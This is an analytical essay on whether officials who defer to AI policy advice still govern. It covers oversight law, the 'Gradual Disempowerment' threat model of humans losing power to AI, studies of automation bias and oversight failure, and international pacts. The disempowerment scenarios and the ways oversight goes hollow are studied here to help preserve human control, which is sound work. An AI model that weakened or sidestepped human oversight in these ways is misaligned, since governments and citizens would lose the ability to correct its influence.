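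American courts have taken a similar position. In 1936, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear" in a dispute over the fees the agriculture secretary had set for livestock dealers. When the dispute returned in 1941, the court said the dealers' lawyers should never have questioned the secretary about how he had studied the evidence. Officials therefore have a duty to consider the evidence, but outsiders usually can't check whether they have.

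A 2025 Supreme Court case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, involved an arrangement that resembles AI advice on a tax even more closely. American phone companies pay a levy that subsidises service for poor and rural customers. A private non-profit company makes the financial projections used to set the rate, which takes effect unless the Federal Communications Commission acts within 14 days. The court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three because the commission could still change the figures. This is close to the third degree of deference, in which advice stands unless an official steps in.

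### A minister signs a tax rate

Some British ministers can set import duties by regulation. Suppose one of them asks an AI system about the 14% duty on bicycles, and it recommends 8%. She spends 20 minutes on a two-page summary, finds it sensible and signs the regulation. She hasn't checked the forecasts behind it and wouldn't know how. The table applies each rule to her decision, as if she were subject to all of them.

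| Rule | Did she break it? | What might have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | No. The rate applies to goods and isn't a decision about a particular person | Letting software alone decide which importers to penalise |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No. Tax policy isn't on the high-risk list | Once the rule applies, supplying a benefits system that staff can't overrule |
| No dictation or fettering | No. She was free to choose another rate | Promising always to adopt the system's figure |
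| Duty to inquire | Probably not, if the summary covered the main effects | Signing with no information about bicycle makers |
| Duty to consider | Probably not. She read the summary and thought about it | Signing a pile of orders unread |
| Duty to give reasons | No. English law has no general duty to give reasons, and the summary supplies some | Giving none where a statute required them |
| American limits on delegation | No. She took advice and made the final decision | Letting the system issue the order itself |

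So the law prevents a government from formally handing the decision to a machine, but it requires very little judgement from the person who signs. The courts would have even less to examine for income tax, because Parliament sets the rate and British judges can't strike down an Act over how a minister came to propose it.

Now suppose the minister had studied bicycles for a month and wanted to keep the 14% duty. She signs the 8% order anyway, because the opposition has promised to adopt whatever the system recommends and she is afraid of losing her seat. The argument about competition predicts this, and it would probably be lawful too. Dictation means treating someone else's instruction as binding, which is different from fearing an election loss. An Australian judge quoted in *Carrascalao* refers to "the types of influence to which Ministers are legitimately subject". The rule against dictation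 therefore wouldn't protect her from competition.

### Could courts demand more?

Huq thinks they could do so under existing law. He argues that an authority that relies heavily on an AI recommendation should have to find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. The minister would then need to know how well the system had predicted the effects of earlier duties. English courts have also held that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is that she has the relevant information, and an official setting a tax rate has a lot of discretion. Paul Craig, the author of a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the present standard is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens important interests.

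*The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Lord Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, describes two cases in which British courts examined automated systems closely. One concerned people on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, who sometimes received two monthly salaries within one assessment period because their payday fell on a weekend. The system cut their benefit as if they had earned twice as much. The government said it needed simple rules to automate millions of payments, but the Court of Appeal found the result irrational. The court would presumably have ruled the same way if a clerk had done the calculation, so the case protects people from absurd results but doesn't stop officials from deferring to automated systems.

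The other case is more of a problem for the finding about signatures. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had broken equality law by using facial recognition without checking, either themselves or through someone independent, that the software wasn't unacceptably biased by race or sex. A British minister who sets a duty by regulation must also consider its effects on equality, even if an AI system recommended the rate. But this requirement covers only discrimination and related matters, so a minister who had met it could still accept the rest of the advice unchecked.

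American law also forbids rubber-stamping. A federal appeals court held in 2004 that an agency may take an outsider's advice but may not simply approve decisions that others have made. Rubber-stamping is hard to prove, however. In *Carrascalao*, the evidence showed how little time the minister had, but a minister who knew about the case could avoid leaving such evidence by keeping the file on her desk until the next day.

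### Are governments loosening the rules?

Nobody seems to have weakened the rules against dictation and fettering to help governments adopt AI. These rules place almost no burden on a government, since a minister can comply by signing the decision herself. Rules that require checks, explanations or delays are a better test of whether legal limits survive competition, and several changed in 2025 and 2026.

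The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems a week before most of them were due to start. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 is among the postponed rules. For systems built into products, the new date is August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that one reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards they needed before the rules applied. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) also mentions the aim of reducing the regulatory burden. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* blames the AI race for a wider shift away from regulation, but Privacy International is a campaign group, and unfinished standards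 would have been a problem even without a race.

The same law also tightened some rules. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Governments lose little to their rivals by banning such systems, so the bans don't show that rules on human oversight would last if they put governments at a disadvantage.

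Britain made a more lasting change with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. The old restrictions on fully automated decisions now apply mainly to those using sensitive data, such as medical records. Organisations can automate other significant decisions more freely if they tell people, let them object and offer human intervention. The data protection regulator, the ICO, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. Lord Sales connects the reform to the government's wish to encourage innovation.

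The Act does define a decision as automated if it involves no "meaningful" human involvement. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the ICO's draft guidance says that the human must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to override it, and that rubber-stamping doesn't count. That is stricter than any requirement the minister faced over bicycles. But ministers can change what counts as meaningful by regulation, if Parliament approves. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently, and the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions was still unfinished in November.

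Competition also limited how far Britain could change its data protection law. British companies benefit from an EU decision that lets personal data flow freely to the UK, and Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live* reports that the government avoided a more sweeping overhaul for fear of losing that decision. A large market with strict rules can therefore make its trading partners keep strict rules too. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* and demanded immediate action.

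The United States cited competition most openly. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to speed up their use of AI in memo M-25-21. The memo followed an executive order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). MeriTalk reported that an official fact sheet redefined agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

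The memo still requires human oversight and appeals for high-impact uses. Agencies must stop using systems that don't comply, though they can grant waivers if they report them publicly (Hunton, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*). The Federation of American Scientists found that the memo has elements similar to those in the Biden administration's memo but leaves more to each agency.

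In all three places, some requirement for human oversight has survived, but governments have delayed it, narrowed it or made it easier to waive. The rules are weakest in security, where rivals put the most pressure on governments. For Britain's intelligence services, a decision no longer counts as automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", even if nobody takes that opportunity. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, though that is partly because EU treaties leave national security to member states.

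Requiring officials to check policy advice properly would take fewer staff than requiring them to review individual cases. If a government received 200 major AI recommendations a year and an official spent two days testing each one, the work would occupy about two people. Spending 20 minutes reviewing each of two million benefit claims would occupy more than 400 people. For policy advice, the two-day delay would be a bigger problem than the staffing.

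## If officials keep the right to refuse, do they still govern?

A minister who signs whatever an AI system recommends usually stays within the law, because she could have refused. Similarly, a UK bill becomes law only with royal assent, which the monarch may legally withhold. According to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*, a monarch last withheld it in 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a bill on the Scottish militia. UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* describes assent today as a formality. Pessimists about AI expect ministers to end up like the monarch, with formal authority but no real authority.

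### How the royal veto fell out of use

No law abolished the British monarch's veto. Monarchs needed Parliament to approve taxes, so they came to appoint ministers who had a majority in the House of Commons. A monarch who rejected those ministers' bills risked losing the government and finding that nobody else could form one. Even Anne was following her ministers' advice when she vetoed a Scottish militia bill in 1708. A French fleet was carrying a rival claimant to the throne towards Scotland, and the ministers feared that the militia might support him. George V considered refusing a bill to give Ireland its own parliament, but signed it in 1914.

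Each generation that passed without a monarch refusing a bill made refusing riskier. Royal Central's opinion article *If King Charles refused Royal Assent* argues that a refusal today would end the monarchy. That may be an exaggeration, but if a king believed it, he would assent to almost any bill.

The monarch has kept some influence at an earlier stage. Parliament can't pass a bill that affects the Crown's interests until the monarch consents. In 2021, The Guardian reported that Elizabeth II's lawyer had used this procedure in 1973 to get a bill changed so that her private wealth would stay secret. Similarly, a minister who never rejects an AI's recommendation could still influence policy by deciding what to ask it.

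Few people in Britain mind that the monarch can't in practice use the royal veto, because the authority went to politicians they can vote out. If ministers lose authority to AI, it could go to the company that owns the system, whoever sets its goals, or nobody.

### Why governments serve their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that elections are only part of the reason governments serve people. Governments also need people to work, pay taxes, fight, staff public offices and obey most laws without being forced. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot. The paper cites "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue, as evidence that governments listen less to citizens they don't depend on.

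AI could replace people in all of these roles. Suppose a government raises £80 billion a year from workers and £20 billion from AI companies. If a tenth of its workers went on strike for a year, it could lose £8 billion. If the proportions were reversed, the same strike would cost it £2 billion, and the government could wait for the strikers to give up. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would also make the government less dependent on police and soldiers who might disobey.

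Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to push governments toward relying on AI. A state that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind rivals that use AI. AI administration is also likely to be faster and cheaper. It gives rulers more control, since an AI system that works as intended doesn't take bribes, build its own following or refuse an order out of conscience. The paper quotes MacInnes and colleagues, whose research on competition between states concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". These pressures don't depend on an AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone.

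In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than ever but have less say. Elections continue and politicians still appear to make the decisions, but they increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens who object struggle to follow the systems' reasoning, and officials may need another AI system to review it.

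In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer protect even their basic interests. The state pursues its own survival, nobody can understand the law without AI, and the government treats human participation as a source of delay or a security risk. AI-run companies might also outbid people for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable even as the economy grows quickly.

The obvious remedies can create new dependence. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would rely on the state for money, while the state would no longer need them. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours that people living on such payments might become full-time activists, because campaigning for a larger share would be their only way to get ahead. He thinks this would make politics unstable and give governments a reason to weaken their citizens' influence.

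The paper argues from incentives but gives little evidence of how strong they are. Retired people are hard for its argument to explain. They do little paid work, and in many rich countries they receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. Norway, already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But in these countries people still count the votes and enforce court rulings, so the examples can't show what would happen if AI did those jobs too.

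Citizens and officials could also lose power separately. A prime minister with obedient AI advisers and an automated police force might have more real authority than any of her predecessors, while voters had less power than before. If competition forced her to follow the AI advisers' recommendations, she would lose authority too.

### Who gets the blame

Officials may stop using a right to refuse AI advice because a mistake is safer for them if they followed the AI than if they overrode it. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted this for medicine. They argued that once AI diagnoses better than doctors, American malpractice law will require hospitals to use it. A doctor who overrode it would then be taking "a terrible malpractice risk", even if she had good reasons in that case.

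The law might not develop that way. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz argues that doctors should have no duty to rely on AI unless their institution has endorsed it and they understand it well enough to judge when to trust it.

Experiments with mock jurors support part of the prediction. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people read about radiologists being sued for missing an abnormality, in one case bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

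| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| It also missed the bleeding, and its all-clears are sometimes wrong (with the rate) | about 33% |
| It found the bleeding | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but participants were much harsher when the AI had been right. The study tested only missed abnormalities, so it can't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and ordered unnecessary surgery. Still, the effect of publishing error rates suggests a simple way to protect officials who override AI advice. If voters knew that an AI adviser was wrong about one recommendation in ten, they might be more willing to forgive a minister who rejected good advice because he wrongly suspected a mistake.

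The order in which people work matters too. In a follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, 75% held the radiologist liable if he had looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Only 53% did when he had first read the scan by himself and then again with the AI's result. Jurors seem more lenient towards a doctor who has clearly formed his own opinion. But this may not last, since one of the researchers says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that attitudes are changing quickly along with the technology.

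Ministers rarely face juries, so bail judges who have to win elections are a closer comparison. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election, but returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. The extra detentions made little difference to how many defendants misbehaved before trial. These judges may simply have wanted to look tough, which an algorithm's recommendation to detain made easier.

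Recommendations can also protect judges who are lenient. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, as well as what the judge expects the defendant to do. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it.

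It is less clear that the public would be more forgiving. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness* (2024), a survey experiment with 1,098 Chinese citizens, found that respondents blamed the government less for errors that officials made with AI than for purely human ones. But *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a Dutch experiment with 2,483 people, found that respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by staff. American experiments described a judge who released a drunk driver who later killed someone. People blamed the judge about equally whether he had followed an algorithm or overridden it, though those who trusted experts most were harsher if he had overridden it.

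So Carl Shulman's prediction that voters will punish politicians for defying a trusted AI may come true mainly among voters who already trust experts. A politician may still follow the advice if she wrongly expects other voters to punish her too. The Dutch respondents also held public bodies more responsible for an algorithm they had built than for one they had bought. This could encourage a government to buy advice from an outside company, even if it would have more control over its own system.

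### How officials stop checking

Officials may also stop refusing because they no longer check the advice. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee these algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight helps governments justify using faulty algorithms. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their oversight works before they use an algorithm.

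Automation bias is one possible reason for such failures, but not everyone has it. In *Decision-makers' Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) found no sign of it in Dutch experiments, including one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually wary. Real judges also differ widely in how often they follow risk scores, according to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

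Workload and paperwork may matter more than trust. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups by "employment potential". It scored 24 answers, eight from existing records and the rest from an interview with a counsellor. About a third fell into the lowest group. They could get almost no help and had no right to appeal.

Counsellors could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Almost half of the counsellors had changed a result at least once. Each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, so at this rate they would change one or two results in their entire caseload.

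To change a result, counsellors had to type a justification, and an on-screen message reminded them that the system recorded every change. They also had little time to find mistakes. In December 2014, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in.

The counsellors were less obedient than the 0.58% suggests, because they also chose how to ask the questions and which answers to tick. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people whose main problem was not having an address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest group whatever the software calculated. Counsellors could use their own judgement this way without leaving a record of an override.

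The authority that the counsellors lost went mostly to other officials, not to a machine. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared the algorithm with the law it was supposed to apply and traced the differences largely to decisions by the labour ministry and the employment services, rather than by programmers. A later government withdrew the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that it violated data protection standards, and no rival country gained an advantage as a result.

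Eventually, a government may have nobody left who can check an AI's advice. Suppose a finance ministry has 40 economists who can test an AI's budget forecast. If it stops hiring and 8% of them leave each year, it will have about 17 after ten years and seven or eight after 20. If a new economist needs ten years of experience to do the job, the ministry can't quickly replace the ones it lost. Froomkin and colleagues predict the same for medicine, where hospitals that need fewer specialists will also train fewer.

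They also point out that errors become harder to discover when everyone follows the same system. If AI gets a diagnosis wrong and every doctor acts on it, no hospital will collect evidence that another treatment works better. Similarly, if every finance minister accepted a recommended deficit of 2.4% of national income, nobody would learn what happens at 3%. An occasional override therefore gives other governments useful evidence, even when it turns out badly.

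### Can a loyal adviser take power away?

Shulman accepts deference to a loyal adviser because leaders would still choose the goal. Suppose the finance minister wants the smallest deficit that won't force any hospital to close. Her adviser works out that this is 2.4%, and she accepts the figure without checking. She gets what she wanted with less work and is still in control, like a passenger who tells a taxi driver where to go.

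This argument works best for people who know what they want before they ask. A minister often forms her aims while reading about a problem, so an adviser can influence those aims by choosing what to include in the briefing. An AI system could forecast how many minutes a new railway would save commuters, but how much people would miss a marsh destroyed to build it would be harder to measure. After a year of briefings about minutes saved, the transport minister might come to see saving time as the purpose of transport policy. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano's concern that machine learning will make us better at getting "what we can measure".

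Voters can be influenced in the same way. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud said that people who once fought over Wikipedia articles now have reason to fight over how ChatGPT presents controversial subjects. If the same system advises a minister and informs the voters who judge her, it could change what they all want without disobeying anyone.

Critics reply that owners and voters could still give AI systems new aims if the results were obviously bad. If people were going hungry, a party that promised to feed them instead of building more data centres should do well in an election. On this view, AI is more likely to concentrate power among the people who own it than to leave everyone powerless. That would be terrible for most citizens, but some people would still be in control.

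Duvenaud agrees that loyal AI advisers are the best reason for hope, because they could warn people early and help them resist. But he says this might not be enough, because people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as governments did before the First World War. He adds that governments may refuse to let citizens have fully loyal advisers, since these would help organise an effective protest or even a coup. The state would then have AI that did whatever it asked, while everyone else had "hobbled civilian versions".

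This is a serious problem for the idea that voters can always change the aims. They would be bargaining with a government that had better advice than they did and needed them less than before. They could still vote, but nobody knows how much influence that would give them without the threat of strikes or of soldiers refusing orders.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that humans have much control to lose. "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" he asked in a response quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Mowshowitz replies that no single group was in charge, but that every government and company has needed people's cooperation and has broken down when it strayed too far from what those people wanted. He also expects owners who insist on approving their AI systems' decisions to lose to owners who let the systems act alone. If he is right,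 owners may keep control only in name.

Cowen has a point about ministers, who already depend on experts they can't check. Few ministers could repeat the calculations behind a pension forecast. But the actuaries who make the forecast will need pensions themselves, and they can resign or talk to a journalist if a minister misuses their work. A perfectly loyal AI adviser would do neither, so the minister would have more control over it than over human experts, and the public would lose people who might have warned them.

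### Telling delegation from nominal control

Since perfect compliance doesn't show whether a minister has delegated sensibly or lost control, researchers could look at what happens when something changes.

| Test | Sign of delegation | Sign of nominal control |
|---|---|---|
| Slip false recommendations in among the real ones | Officials catch most serious errors | They approve errors as readily as sound advice |
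| Ask officials for their own view before they see the AI's | They sometimes disagree and keep their view | They have no view, or always drop it |
| Change the aims given to the AI | Its recommendations change to match | They stay the same even when the new aims should matter |
| Stop using the system for a month | Work slows down but continues | Officials can't make decisions |
| Follow governments that override and turn out to be right | They usually survive | They lose power anyway |

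Airports already use the first method. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether security staff notice them. Suppose two job centres each planted 50 wrong results. Staff who changed only 0.58% of them would probably catch none, while staff who caught 60% would catch about 30. The test would make that difference clear even if both centres had the same override rate on ordinary cases. With policy advice, somebody would have to stop a false recommendation before it became law, and a minister makes too few major decisions for 50 tests a year. Her department could instead test the staff who brief her.

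Asking officials for their own view first would also keep them in practice. If voters react like the mock jurors, it would make voters more forgiving of a minister who turned out to be wrong. But it means doing much of the work twice, which a government under competitive pressure would be tempted to stop.

Kulveit and colleagues propose other indicators, including how complex legislation has become and how large a role AI plays in making policy. These would help show how fast governments are changing, but they mostly measure how much governments use AI. A government that had delegated carefully might score as high as one that had lost control. They also suggest measuring how well elections and other democratic processes still influence policy, which is more useful but harder to do. If a new government with different aims ends up with its predecessor's policies, AI may be the cause, but so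 may pressure from bond investors or a lack of money.

A government could also have only nominal control even if its staff pass every test. Better training and more careful checking wouldn't help if a prime minister knows exactly what is wrong with a recommendation but signs it to keep office, much as the minister cut the bicycle duty against her own judgement.

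## Can governments agree to keep the freedom to override?

A prime minister who approves bad AI advice for fear of losing office could safely reject it if rival governments promised not to exploit her refusal. Premise 6 is that governments can't make such a promise work. Whether this is true depends on how much each government would gain by breaking the promise and whether the others would notice.

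### A game between two governments

Imagine two rival countries with equally good AI advisers. Each government can either keep its own judgement, with officials checking the advice and overriding it when they disagree, or defer to the advice. Having people make the decisions is worth 3 points to each government. If only one government defers, it gains a lead worth 5 points and its rival loses 5. If both defer, neither gains a lead, and both have given up something they valued. In each cell, the first number is this government's score and the second is its rival's.

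| | Rival keeps its judgement | Rival defers |
|---|---|---|
| This government keeps its judgement | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| This government defers | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

This government does better by deferring to AI advice, whatever its rival does. It scores 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps its own judgement, and 0 instead of −2 if the rival defers. The rival can work out the same thing, so both defer and score 0, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both kept their judgement. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to keep their judgement doesn't help, because each government gains by breaking it.

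If the lead is worth only 2 points, neither government has any reason to defer, so they don't need an agreement. Against a rival that keeps its judgement, a government scores 3 by doing the same and 2 by deferring. Against a rival that defers, it scores 1 by keeping its judgement and 0 by deferring. Much of civilian policy may be like this, since the advantage from better advice is often small and officials who override well can do better than those who always defer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set aside the equivalent case in their model of arms races, because a state that gains nothing by arming doesn't need a treaty to stop it.

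Governments also have no reason to agree to keep the override if both do better by deferring. Suppose AI advice brings each government that follows it an extra 4 points at nobody's expense, perhaps by preventing pandemics. If both defer, they score 4 each, which beats 3. This is roughly the world that Carl Shulman hopes for. If the extra benefit is only 2 points, the dilemma returns, and the temptation to defer alone grows from 5 points to 7. Two governments may also disagree about how much human judgement is worth, and then one of them will see no point in a treaty.

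Rivals who face each other every year have more to lose by cheating. Say each government keeps its judgement until it catches the other deferring, and defers from then on. Let δ be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this one, and *p* the chance each year that its rival catches it. Keeping the promise is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Deferring in secret is worth 5/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)), because the government collects 5 points a year until its rival finds out and nothing afterwards. The promise holds if

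*p* ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(3δ).

| Weight on next year (δ) | Lowest yearly chance of detection that keeps the promise |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 100% |

Patient governments can therefore keep such an agreement even with quite poor monitoring. A leader who expects to lose the next election is less patient, and may defer to AI advice even if the rival government is likely to detect it.

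Repetition doesn't help if one year's lead would settle the rivalry for good. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) makes a similar point about limits on AI development. If a large lead in AI would last, the country in front has no reason to accept monitoring that gives its rivals warning. He writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

### A tax floor with one large exemption

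Governments have partly escaped a similar contest, the race to cut company taxes. In October 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a global minimum tax. Multinationals with yearly revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they operate.

The tax works because a country gains very little by staying out. If a haven taxes £100 million of a company's profits at 5%, it collects £5 million, and the company's home country can collect the missing £10 million. The company pays £15 million either way, so the haven may as well take all of it. If the home country doesn't collect the £10 million, the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the company operates try to collect it, as Bloomberg Government's *Nations Can Fight, But There’s No Flight From Global Minimum Tax* explains.

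Tax havens have responded much as this reasoning predicts. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the tax. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes a Financial Times interview in which Guernsey's treasury lead said that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of it. More than 60 countries and territories now apply the rules, according to Leigh Thomas of Reuters, and the OECD estimates that they raised an extra €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, their first year.

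That estimate comes from *MNE responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, which compared multinationals just above the €750 million threshold with others just below it. The larger companies' tax rates rose, with little sign that they cut jobs or investment. But the evidence covers only one year, and the OECD, which ran the negotiations, is assessing its own project.

The United States then went back on its 2021 promise to accept other countries' use of the rules. After President Trump returned to office, it threatened to impose retaliatory taxes on countries that applied the backstop (Vella's *The Global Minimum Tax and The Future of International Taxation* (2025)). In June 2025, the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies, and the administration asked Congress to drop the retaliatory tax (Bloomberg Government's *Treasury Deal Kills 'Revenge Tax' That Spooked Wall Street* (2025)).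 The wider group of 147 countries and territories accepted the exemption in January 2026. Republican committee chairmen warned that they would still retaliate if anyone was slow to apply it (The Fiscal Times' *Global Minimum Tax Deal Wins Approval, With Exemptions for US* (2026)).

The exemption is large but not complete. *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* (Milin and Georges, 2026) explains that a country can still charge American companies 15% on profits they make inside its borders, but it can't collect tax that a third country has chosen not to charge them. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it applies to a company's combined foreign income. In the paper's example, a company makes $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other. A 15% minimum on the combined $200 costs it another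 $10, whereas a 15% minimum in each country costs it another $15. Milin and Georges work for a coalition that campaigns against tax avoidance, and even they prefer the weakened system to none.

So far only the United States qualifies for the exemption. Other countries can apply in 2027 and 2028, and members will review the arrangement by 2029. The OECD (2026) expects the tax to reduce profit shifting by 23% to 45%, even with the exemption. Vella is more pessimistic, because countries still want to attract mobile companies, though the rules restrain them. The January package also treats some tax incentives more generously, which gives governments another way to compete.

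A pact on AI advice would lack the mechanism that made the tax work, which lets another treasury collect the difference when a haven undercuts the minimum. If a government defers to AI and its army or economy improves as a result, no other country can take that gain. Rivals could threaten trade sanctions instead, but the American case suggests that a powerful country can respond with its own threats. An exemption would also do more damage to a pact than to the tax. The tax still raises money from other countries' companies if it spares American ones, but a promise not to defer would be of little use to China if it didn't cover the United States.

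### Why the 1963 test ban held

Arms control is a closer comparison, because each side fears that the other will gain a military advantage by cheating. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans were asking for seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors could also spy.

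They couldn't agree, so the treaty they signed with Britain that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Each side could check compliance without the other's permission, because explosions in the air scatter radioactive debris that aircraft can sample far away. The United States also launched satellites that October to watch for the flashes. None of the three countries is known to have tested a weapon in the atmosphere since.

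The ban also left the two superpowers free to test underground, which they did hundreds of times, so neither had much to gain by cheating. France and China refused to sign. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern across the Cold War, when most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself. They attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their government attack. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period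 applied to battleships and other capital ships, which spies could count.

Even good verification can't save an agreement that one side no longer wants. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors into missile bases and factories. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists two more abandoned treaties, one on observation flights and one on conventional forces in Europe. In 2023, Russia also suspended the transparency process of New START, a treaty on long-range weapons.

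### The Manchester Compact

The most prominent current proposal for an agreement on human control comes from Britain. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that countries should unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their November summit, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

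Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

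Burnham's main worry is that AI systems could soon build their successors with little or no human involvement. The compact therefore covers how companies develop AI and keep it safe, and none of its four guardrails deals with how far leaders rely on AI advice. A minister who signed every recommendation from a safe and obedient system would satisfy them all. She could still step in at any time, as she could under the 2024 American and Chinese promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control.

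If the compact succeeded, it could even encourage officials to defer to AI. The first guardrail is meant to make AI systems more trustworthy, which would give officials less reason to check their advice. But independent experts might publish how often a system is wrong and on which subjects, which would help officials decide when to override it. Tighter control over development might also delay the point at which nobody can check the advice.

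The compact is still a proposal, and the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, may not want it. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which assumes that the president makes the decisions.

### Could anyone verify that a government isn't deferring?

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so Daley thinks outsiders could monitor it to some extent. Asking a finished model for advice is harder to monitor because it takes only a few seconds on a phone, and the same system may both translate letters and recommend a budget. An inspector who found an AI system in a finance ministry would learn almost nothing about how the ministry used it. Drawing on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Daley describes a similar difficulty with biological weapons. A fermenter can make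 beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, while a missile silo has few innocent uses.

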